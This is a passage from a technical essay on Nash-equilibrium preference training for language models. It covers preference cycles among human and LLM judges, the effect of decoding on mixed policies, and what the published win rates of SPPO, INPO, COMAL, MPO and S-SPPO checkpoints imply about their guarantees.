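Elections usually have many voters and few candidates, and cycles are very rare in them. *BallotRank* (2026) finds a majority winner in all but two of 538 ranked-choice elections in the United States and in 1,056 of 1,070 Scottish council elections. Of 22,309 polls from a free online voting service, which differ greatly in size, only 73.6% had a majority winner.

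Language models often serve as the judge in training, so cycles in their preferences matter as much as cycles in people's. Xu, Ruis and colleagues (2025), in *Investigating Non-Transitivity in LLM-as-a-Judge*, had two GPT models compare the outputs of three other models on the AlpacaEval instructions. Jahan, Iqbal and Ray Choudhury (2026), in *LFQA-HP-1M*, tested three newer judges on long answers to questions. The lowest rate of cycles comes from *JEV versus LLMs* (2026), in which an automatic judge, JEV, compared every pair among 80 responses from political science research.

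| Judges | Items | What the rate counts | Rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 designers | 4 images | Prompts with a majority cycle | 6–15% |
| 5 raters | 4 kinds of sushi | Groups with a majority cycle | 10.7% |
| 5 raters | 4 films | Groups with a majority cycle | 14.6% |
| 5 raters | 4 photo-style images | Groups with a majority cycle | 6.0% |
| Online voters | Poll options | Polls without a majority winner | 26.4% |
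| US voters | Candidates | Elections without a majority winner | 0.4% |
| Scottish voters | Candidates | Elections without a majority winner | 1.3% |
| GPT-4-Turbo | Outputs of 3 models | Instructions with inconsistent preferences | 4.0–8.5% |
| GPT-3.5-Turbo | Outputs of 3 models | Instructions with inconsistent preferences | 20.9–22.9% |
| GPT-4o | Long answers | Cycles among testable triples | 4.7% |
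| Llama-4-Scout | Long answers | Cycles among testable triples | 12.2% |
| Gemini-2.5-flash | Long answers | Cycles among testable triples | 15.3% |
| JEV | 80 responses | Cycles among all triples | 0.8% |

The rates count different things. A prompt with ten responses has 120 triples, so a 5% rate per triple means six cycles per prompt on average. Yet the prompt may still have a majority winner if the cycles involve only weaker responses. Pokharel, Farabi and colleagues (2026), in *Can LLMs Rank?*, describe a standard way to count cycles from the number of comparisons s_i that each of n responses wins:

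number of cyclic triples = n(n − 1)(n − 2)/6 − Σ s_i(s_i − 1)/2

The same counts determine whether there is a majority winner, which matters for mixing. A majority winner exists exactly when some response wins all n − 1 of its comparisons.

Cycles are more common among responses of similar quality. With GPT-4-Turbo as the judge, Xu and colleagues found the 8.5% rate when all three models performed about equally well, and 4.0% when each was clearly better than the next. Self-play compares responses from a single policy, which tend to be close in quality, so its cycle rates are probably nearer the upper end of the range. Cycles are also more common with weaker judges, and Pokharel and colleagues find the same pattern across earlier studies.

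Xu and colleagues trace some of these cycles to the judge's bias toward the response in a particular position, which they reduced by presenting each pair in both orders. *Multiple latent orderings better predict language model preferences* (2026) suggests that a language model may also switch between several rankings. Each ranking is consistent, but the combined answers can form a cycle, as they can in a group of people. Training against such a judge would produce a mixed policy even where human preferences have a clear winner.

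Averaging over prompts can hide cycles. After balancing the order of the responses, Xu and colleagues found no cycles between whole models, although the same judge's preferences formed cycles on individual instructions. Human votes between whole models do not fit a set of scores perfectly. *Attention-Limited Reward Learning* (2026) tested 15,001 decisive Chatbot Arena votes on 32 models and found a larger cyclic component than chance would explain (p = 0.008). That component measures how far the odds depart from any set of scores, so it can be present without any majority cycles.

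No measurement in the table gives the share of ordinary text prompts on which people's preferences produce no majority winner. The figures for people suggest that this share is small when opinions broadly agree and the panel is large. In that case, mixing matters on a minority of prompts, probably those with several good answers or a real difference in taste.

### How decoding changes the policy

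Decoding settings determine how the network's probabilities turn into text, and they can undo the mixing on prompts with a mixed equilibrium. The table shows how several settings affect the exact equilibrium policy of the A, B, C game, treating each response as a single choice.

| Decoding | A | B | C | Worst-case win rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Temperature 1 | 33.3% | 50.0% | 16.7% | 50.0% |
| Temperature 2 | 34.1% | 41.8% | 24.1% | 48.1% |
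| Temperature 0.8 | 32.5% | 53.9% | 13.6% | 48.7% |
| Temperature 0.5 | 28.6% | 64.3% | 7.1% | 45.7% |
| Most probable response only | 0% | 100% | 0% | 40.0% |
| Smallest set with at least 80% | 40.0% | 60.0% | 0% | 44.0% |
| Best of 2, majority judge | 44.4% | 41.7% | 13.9% | 45.0% |
| Best of 4, scores B > C > A | 1.2% | 93.8% | 5.0% | 42.1% |

Sampling at temperature T raises each probability to the power 1/T and rescales the results to add to one. At T = 0.5 this squares the probabilities, which makes C rare. Then an opponent who always answers A does well, because only C beats A.

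Language models apply the temperature to each token, which generally gives a different result than applying it to whole responses. Suppose the first token decides between B and the other two responses, and a second token decides between A and C. The first choice is 50–50, so squaring the probabilities leaves it unchanged. Squaring changes the second from 2/3 and 1/3 to 80% and 20%. The policy now answers A 40% of the time, B 50% and C 10%, and guarantees 48%. If the first token decides between A and the other two, the same setting gives 20%, 72% and 8%, with a guarantee of 45.2%. The loss therefore depends on how the responses divide into tokens, which is unrelated to their quality.

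Different wordings of the same answer cause a similar problem. Suppose the model writes B in two equally good ways, each with probability 1/4. The most probable string is then A, at 1/3, and a decoder that always returns it guarantees a win rate of only 20%. Splitting B's probability between these wordings doesn't harm the equilibrium, but this decoder treats them as different answers. Halpern and colleagues point out that near-copies are a problem even for the equilibrium. If a new wording beats the old one 50.1% of the time and does just as well against everything else, it takes over all of the old wording's probability.

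Top-p sampling truncates a distribution by keeping the smallest set of tokens whose probabilities add to at least p. Applied to whole responses at p = 0.8, it removes C and lowers the guarantee to 44%. If truncation removes q of the probability over whole responses, no win rate can change by more than q. For a single token at p = 0.95, this limits the change to five percentage points. Over 200 tokens the limit becomes useless, because the remaining responses could account for as little as 0.95^200 of the original probability, or about 0.004%.

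**Best-of-n selection.** A service can also draw n responses and return the one that a scoring model or judge ranks highest. With fixed scores, this approaches a deterministic policy as n grows. In the table, a service that draws four responses returns B almost 94% of the time.

Pairwise judges have a subtler effect. If two draws differ and the judge always picks the one that most raters prefer, the guarantee falls to 45%. But if the judge picks each response with the probability that a random rater would prefer it, the chance of returning y is

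2 π(y) P(y ≻ π)

At an equilibrium π that gives y positive probability, P(y ≻ π) = 1/2, so this equals π(y). Judging by one fresh vote from a random rater preserves the equilibrium, but using a perfect majority judge does not.

Decoding can also improve a checkpoint that has not reached equilibrium. If a policy is perfect except that 10% of its responses are nonsense that always loses, it guarantees a win rate of only 45%, and truncation that removes only the nonsense raises this to 50%. Lower temperatures help when a majority winner exists and is already the most probable response. For example, if A beats B 60% of the time and C 80% of the time, a checkpoint that answers A, B and C with probabilities of 60%, 30% and 10% guarantees 44%. Squaring the probabilities and renormalizing them raises this to 47.4%, and always giving the most probable response raises it to 50%. The best setting therefore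 differs between prompts, but services often use one setting for all of them.

### Whether tuned models keep the right randomness

A mixed equilibrium requires the network to give each response with roughly the right frequency. Language models are often bad at this after tuning. In 2024, Yiming Zhang and coauthors asked Llama-2-13B-chat for a uniformly random number between one and ten, and it strongly favored five. When they asked Mistral-7B-Instruct for a random first name, it chose Avery about 40 times as often as the name occurs in the US population.

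Robert Kirk and coauthors found in 2023 that RLHF also makes models' ordinary text substantially less diverse. OpenAI reported the same year that GPT-4's confidence in its answers to multiple-choice questions closely matched how often they were right before post-training, but matched much less well afterwards. That test concerned factual accuracy, so it is only indirect evidence about mixing between good responses.

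Halpern and colleagues use the term preference collapse for training that amplifies majority views and makes responses less diverse. In RLHF, for example, if 60% of people prefer response A to response B, the Bradley–Terry scores give A odds of 1.5 to 1. If the reference model picks both equally often, RLHF raises these odds to the power 1/τ, where τ is the strength of the KL penalty on the scale of the scores. The trained model then gives A 60% of the time at τ = 1 and 98.3% of the time at τ = 0.1.

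Nash training differs because its target is random when a prompt has no majority winner. Losing diversity is an error on such a prompt, though it is correct in theory when a majority winner exists. The experiments on random numbers, diversity and calibration did not train models toward a known mixed equilibrium, so they cannot show how well Nash methods reach one. To test this, a researcher could choose prompts with a measured preference cycle, draw many responses to each, group them by meaning and compare each group's frequency with its equilibrium probability. High diversity alone would not be enough, since a policy can mix many responses in the wrong proportions.

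### How many responses are enough

A policy can come close to an equilibrium's guarantee without using every response in the equilibrium. Ingo Althöfer proved in 1994 that a short list of actions can approximate any randomized strategy in a zero-sum game. Richard Lipton, Evangelos Markakis and Aranyak Mehta extended the idea to more general games in 2003.

The argument draws k responses from an equilibrium policy and puts them on a list, with repeats allowed. The new policy picks one entry at random each time. Against any fixed opposing response, its win rate is the mean of k independent numbers between 0 and 1, whose expected value is at least 1/2. By Hoeffding's inequality, the chance that this mean falls more than ε below 1/2 is at most exp(−2kε²). With N possible opposing responses, the chance that any of them pushes the win rate that low is at most N exp(−2kε²). This is below 1 when

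k > log N / (2ε²)

so at least one list of that length works against every opponent.

If a prompt has a million possible responses, a list of about 2,800 entries guarantees a win rate of 45%. If the possible responses are all 10^901 strings of 200 tokens, about 415,000 entries are enough. That is a long list for a single prompt, and guaranteeing 49% would take 25 times as many entries.

These are upper limits, and small games need far fewer entries. The table gives the best list of each length for the A, B, C game.

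| Entries | Best list | Worst-case win rate |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | B | 40.0% |
| 2 | A, B | 45.0% |
| 3 | A, B, C | 46.7% |
| 4 | A, B, B, C | 47.5% |
| 5 | A, B, B, B, C | 48.0% |
| 6 | A, A, B, B, B, C | 50.0% |

A service could store such a list for each common prompt and pick an entry at random for every request. This would avoid the main weakness of reusing a single stored answer, but only if opponents cannot predict the pick. For new prompts, the developer would first need a policy close to equilibrium, since the list in the argument comes from that policy's responses.

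## What measured win rates show about released checkpoints

A policy's worst-case win rate is its lowest over all opponents, so its win rate against any single opponent is only an upper bound on the worst case. If a checkpoint wins 31% of its comparisons with one rival, its worst-case win rate is at most 31%. A win rate of 80% against one rival adds no information about the worst case, because no policy can guarantee more than 50% against every opponent.

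Good win rates against several opponents may be only weak evidence that a policy has a high guaranteed win rate. In the A, B, C game, the policy that always answers C wins 80% of the time against "always A", 53.3% against a policy that gives each response equally often, and 50% against the equilibrium policy. But it wins only 30% of the time against "always B", so its guaranteed win rate is 30%.

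Each bound holds only for the judge and prompts used to obtain it. A different judge defines a different preference game, so the lowest score from several benchmarks is not a bound for any one of them.

### Scores against GPT-4 Turbo in 2024

In 2024, SPPO's third-round checkpoint, trained from Mistral-7B, reached a length-controlled win rate of 28.53% on AlpacaEval 2.0, where GPT-4 Turbo is both the opponent and the judge. INPO's third-round checkpoint, trained from Llama-3-8B, reached 42.6%. These models and their opponent are now old, but the scores still illustrate what such a benchmark can show.

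The theory allows GPT-4 Turbo as an opponent, because the starting model could in principle write any answer that GPT-4 Turbo gives. An exact equilibrium policy under this judge would therefore win at least half the time, but both checkpoints won less than half.

AlpacaEval computes a length-controlled score by fitting a statistical model to the judge's choices and predicting how often the tested model would have won if both answers had been equally long. Because the fit differs between tested models, the score is not an average over fixed preferences between responses, so it is not strictly a win rate in the preference game.

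The unadjusted win rate, which does match the theory, was 31.02% for the Mistral checkpoint, with a margin of error of about three percentage points. This implies a duality gap of at least 0.38 under this judge, give or take 0.06. SPPO's third-round Llama-3-8B checkpoint had an unadjusted win rate of 39.85%.

The same data can be used to score the averaged policy, which SPPO's theorem covers. The starting Mistral model won 14.72% of its comparisons, and the checkpoints from the three rounds won 23.51%, 27.62% and 31.02%. A policy that picks one of these four models at random for each answer would win the mean of their rates, 24.2%, so the win rate it can guarantee against every opponent under this judge is at most 24.2%. This doesn't contradict the theorem, which gives no guarantee for text after so few rounds.

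### Why the scores fall short of one half

Part of the shortfall may come from the change of judge, since SPPO was trained on PairRM's preferences but GPT-4 Turbo judged the benchmark. An exact equilibrium policy under PairRM would win at least half of these comparisons if PairRM judged them. It could score 31% under GPT-4 Turbo only if the two judges' preferences differed by at least 19 points on average.

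In *S-SPPO*, Chen, Zhu and colleagues (2026) modify SPPO by weakening preferences between responses with similar meanings. They scored checkpoints with two configurations of AlpacaEval's GPT-4 Turbo judge, and the results show how much a judge's settings alone can affect measured win rates.

| Third-round checkpoint | Unadjusted, first judge | Unadjusted, second judge | Length-controlled, first judge | Length-controlled, second judge |
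|---|---|---|---|---|
| SPPO, Mistral-7B | 31.0% | 39.5% | 28.5% | 34.9% |
| S-SPPO, Mistral-7B | 35.1% | 40.3% | 30.8% | 36.1% |
| SPPO, Llama-3-8B | 39.9% | 46.8% | 38.8% | 44.8% |
| S-SPPO, Llama-3-8B | 46.5% | 52.2% | 41.0% | 47.5% |

For S-SPPO, the average answer length is the same under both judges, which suggests that both scored the same answers. Changing the judge raised the unadjusted scores by 5.2 and 5.7 points, enough to move the Llama checkpoint above 50%. Its score under the first judge shows that its guaranteed win rate is below half, while its score under the second gives no useful bound. For SPPO, the differences between judges also reflect new answers, because Chen and colleagues took the first judge's figures from the original SPPO experiments and ran the released checkpoints again for the second.

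A change of judge cannot explain a loss under PairRM itself. SPPO's developers used PairRM to compare their checkpoints with others trained by iterative DPO and iterative IPO, and in the third round IPO beat SPPO. They attribute this to PairRM's bias toward long answers, since IPO's averaged 2,760 characters and SPPO's 2,163. Although the bias is a flaw in PairRM, it is also part of the game SPPO was trained to play, and an equilibrium policy for that game would not lose to longer answers.

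Length adjustment explains little of SPPO's shortfall, since the Mistral checkpoint's unadjusted score is only 2.5 points higher than its adjusted score.

The model's limited capacity probably matters more. A seven-billion-parameter model may be unable to write answers as good as GPT-4 Turbo's, and it was trained only on comparisons between its own responses. But the Mistral checkpoint could do better than it usually did. When SPPO's developers drew 16 answers per question and kept the one PairRM scored highest, the unadjusted win rate rose from 31.0% to 34.9%.

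Training may also have stopped too early, since SPPO's AlpacaEval scores were still rising after three rounds. Its three Llama checkpoints had unadjusted scores of 31.7%, 36.0% and 39.9%. On Arena-Hard, which has 500 difficult questions and uses an older GPT-4 as the opponent, the same checkpoints scored 31.0%, 30.1% and 29.8%. Chen and colleagues describe this decline as a severe collapse, but it is only 1.2 points, and each score has a margin of error of about four points. A developer would choose the third checkpoint based on AlpacaEval but the first based on Arena-Hard.

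### COMAL under its training judge

In their 2026 experiments, Liu and colleagues used the same preference model for training and evaluation, so the judge did not change. They trained Llama-3-8B-Instruct and a fine-tuned Qwen2.5-7B for 18 iterations, with 10,000 prompts in each. For every prompt, they drew five responses and trained on the ones the judge ranked best and worst. COMAL replaced its reference model every six iterations. The table shows how often COMAL's final checkpoint won on AlpacaEval's questions.

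| Opponent | Llama-3-8B | Qwen2.5-7B |
|---|---|---|
| Starting model | 90.4% | 90.7% |
| IPO, one pass over the prompts | 78.4% | 78.6% |
| DPO, one pass over the prompts | 78.6% | 79.5% |
| Iterative IPO, best checkpoint | 60.2% | 56.9% |
| INPO, best checkpoint | 64.2% | 57.9% |
| Iterative IPO, stronger penalty, final checkpoint | 63.0% | not run |
| INPO, stronger penalty, final checkpoint | 86.1% | not run |

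INPO's best Llama checkpoint wins only 35.8% of its comparisons with COMAL, so its worst-case win rate under this judge is at most 35.8%. The corresponding upper bound for iterative IPO is 39.8%. COMAL's upper bound is still 50%, because none of these opponents beat it.

As in the Llama experiment, the starting model is a poor opponent for ranking the Qwen checkpoints. The checkpoint from one pass of IPO beat the starting model 91.4% of the time, slightly more often than COMAL did, but lost to COMAL 78.6% of the time.

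The Llama experiment also changed two things at once. After the first six iterations, COMAL moved its reference model and raised the penalty on each update from 0.002 to 0.1, while the other methods kept one setting throughout. An INPO run with the same penalty change but a fixed reference model would show how much each change contributed. With Qwen, every method used a penalty of 0.002 throughout, so that comparison is better evidence that moving the reference model helps.

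The judge in these two experiments cannot produce a preference cycle. To imitate disagreement between people, Liu and colleagues averaged two Bradley–Terry reward models. If d₁ and d₂ are the score differences between two responses under the two models, then

P(y ≻ y′) = ½ σ(d₁) + ½ σ(d₂)

where σ(z) = 1/(1 + exp(−z)). The result is above 1/2 exactly when σ(d₁) > 1 − σ(d₂). Since 1 − σ(d₂) = σ(−d₂), this means that d₁ + d₂ > 0. The response with the higher total score therefore always wins the majority. As Liu and colleagues point out, no single Bradley–Terry model can reproduce this mixture, but the mixture still puts all responses in one order.

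Unless there are ties, each prompt therefore has a majority winner, and the equilibrium policy always returns it. The experiments compare how well the methods improve a model over many rounds. They do not test whether COMAL can handle cycles with language models, as it did in the three-response game.

GPT-4 judged the same checkpoints on standard benchmarks. The Llama version of COMAL scored 53.5% on AlpacaEval. On Arena-Hard it scored 41.3%, below iterative IPO's 43.8%. Liu and colleagues respond that Arena-Hard uses one fixed opponent and so does not fully match COMAL's objective, which is a good reason not to rank the methods by this score. But an equilibrium policy under the GPT-4 judge would win at least half the time against that opponent too, so COMAL's checkpoint is not an equilibrium policy under that judge.

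### Best and last checkpoints over 42 iterations

Liu and colleagues also trained a smaller model, Qwen2-1.5B, for up to 42 iterations. The judge was a neural network that reads both responses together, so its preferences can form cycles. The table gives COMAL's win rates using each method's best checkpoint and using each method's last checkpoint.

| COMAL's opponent | Best checkpoints | Last checkpoints |
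|---|---|---|
| Starting model | 74.5% | 74.5% |
| DPO | 70.6% | 67.8% |
| IPO | 68.8% | 65.1% |
| Iterative IPO | 55.9% | 54.5% |
| INPO, stronger penalty | 55.2% | 58.4% |
| INPO, weaker penalty | 51.3% | 56.8% |

With 805 questions, the margin of error is about 3.5 points, so COMAL's best checkpoint ties with the best from INPO with the weaker penalty. COMAL's last checkpoint clearly beats INPO's, because INPO began to decline after five passes over the prompts. COMAL's advantage over this version of INPO therefore matters mainly to developers who release the last checkpoint rather than the best one.

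Liu and colleagues acknowledge that their convergence theorem does not cover networks like these. A second version of the theorem allows approximate solutions of the regularized games, but no one can guarantee even those for a neural network, because its training loss may have many poor local minima.

### MPO and S-SPPO

Wang and colleagues tested MPO on safety, starting from a fine-tuned Gemma model with two billion parameters. GPT-4o compared the checkpoint from each round with the starting model.

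| Checkpoint | Wins | Losses | Ties |
|---|---|---|---|
| Round 1 | 51.8% | 21.7% | 26.5% |
| Round 2 | 69.9% | 10.8% | 19.3% |
| Round 3 | 79.5% | 9.6% | 10.9% |
| Without self-play | 30.1% | 15.7% | 54.2% |

If a tie counts as half a win, the last checkpoint's win rate is 85%. This shows a large improvement over the starting model but places no useful limit on the worst case.

Wang and colleagues argue that training without self-play overfits the model to its opponent. The table only weakly supports this, because a model that had overfitted to the starting model should do especially well against it. Another experiment supports MPO's design more directly. MPO did better when it periodically replaced the reference model, in line with the theory, than when it kept the reference model fixed.

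They also trained Llama-3-8B for four rounds and tested it on the Open LLM Leaderboard, which includes mathematics and reasoning tasks. The average score rose from 33.2 for the starting model to 34.0. These scores measure ability without comparing the model to an opponent, so they provide no information about a worst-case win rate.

S-SPPO has its own theoretical guarantee, but for a different game. The method measures the similarity S of two responses and replaces the preference between them with

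P_c(y ≻ y′) = 1/2 + (1 − S)(P(y ≻ y′) − 1/2)

Chen and colleagues introduced this change because PairRM often assigns strong preferences between responses with nearly the same meaning. The new preferences are still antisymmetric, so an equilibrium exists. In the A, B, C game, if B and C have a similarity of 0.5 and A is unlike either, B beats C 60% of the time instead of 70%, and the equilibrium probabilities of A, B and C become 20%, 60% and 20%. Under the original preferences, this policy guarantees a win rate of only 48%. The change may still be an improvement if the original preference for B over C was mostly an error in the preference model.

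S-SPPO also adds a penalty of strength λ when the network represents the preferred and rejected responses similarly. Chen and colleagues prove that an opponent's win rate under the new preferences is then at most 1/2 + 2λM, where M is the upper bound on the size of the penalty term. In their experiments λ is 1 and M can be as large as 1, which gives a limit of 2.5. Since no win rate can exceed 1, this limit guarantees nothing.

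### Which policy each score describes

The developers of these methods chose their checkpoints in different ways.

| Method | Checkpoint scored | How they chose it |
|---|---|---|
| SPPO | Round 3 | Training settings with the highest PairRM win rate on held-out prompts |
| INPO | Round 3 | Last policy |
| COMAL, larger models | Iteration 18 | Last policy |
| COMAL, Qwen2-1.5B | Best and last of up to 42 iterations | Lowest validation loss within each iteration |
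| MPO, Gemma-2B | Rounds 1 to 3 | One from each round |
| S-SPPO | Rounds 1 to 3 | Highest PairRM win rate on held-out prompts in each round |

The convergence results for SPPO and S-SPPO cover only the average of all rounds, not these checkpoints. The last-policy theorems for INPO, COMAL and MPO do not apply either, because these runs did not meet their assumptions.

A score also applies only to the decoding setting used to measure it. SPPO and S-SPPO sampled their training responses at temperature 1, so they compared responses from the policy in the theory. COMAL used temperature 0.8 for its larger models, so each round compared responses from a sharper version of the current policy. A benchmark run at yet another temperature would test a third policy, even with the same weights.

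### Training an opponent against the checkpoint

In a stronger test, the developer would freeze the checkpoint and its decoding settings, then train an opponent model to beat it. For each prompt, both models write a response, and the opponent's reward is the probability that the judge prefers its response. Because the checkpoint doesn't change, this is ordinary reinforcement learning and cannot cycle as self-play can. If the trained opponent wins 65% of the time on new prompts, the checkpoint's guaranteed win rate is at most 35%.

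The opponents behind the language-model scores above were all existing models or models trained with other methods, and none had been optimized against the checkpoint under test.

A version that needs no training takes less compute. The opponent draws n responses from the frozen checkpoint, estimates each one's win rate against the checkpoint, and submits the strongest. If the checkpoint were an exact equilibrium, this opponent could not win more than half the time. In the earlier ten-round run of multiplicative weights, the last policy answers A 91.5% of the time, B 7.0% and C 1.5%. The table shows this opponent's win rate against that policy if its estimates were perfect.

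| Responses drawn | Opponent's win rate | Resulting limit on the guarantee |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 50.0% | 50.0% |
| 16 | 55.8% | 44.2% |
| 100 | 70.4% | 29.6% |
| Unlimited | 76.1% | 23.9% |

The best reply is C, which the checkpoint rarely writes, so sixteen draws usually miss it. An opponent trained from a copy of the checkpoint has the same problem. Training several opponents from different starting models would help, but failing to find a strong one would not prove that none exists.

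COMAL's larger models would be easy to test this way, because their judge ranks all responses by total score. The opponent could draw 16 answers from the checkpoint and submit the one with the highest total. If no two answers tied, that answer would outrank a fresh one from the checkpoint 16 times out of 17. The win rate would depend on how strongly the judge preferred the better answers.

The same test could compare the final, best and averaged policies from one training run, under one judge. Each policy needs its own trained opponent. The developer should choose the best checkpoint using prompts that are not in the test, so that a lucky score does not affect both the choice and the result. Measuring a win rate to within one percentage point takes about 9,600 comparisons, roughly twelve times the number of questions in AlpacaEval.

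In October 2024, Liu and colleagues wrote that, to their knowledge, nobody had implemented an average of several language models' outputs. For this test, it would be enough to draw one checkpoint for each response without revealing the choice to the opponent.

The scores above come from research models with 1.5 to 8 billion parameters, not from commercial products. Such results could be applied to a commercial model only if its developer disclosed which checkpoint it serves, whether it merged that checkpoint's weights with others, and how it decodes responses. Merging creates a new network, so the developer would have to train an opponent against the merged model.
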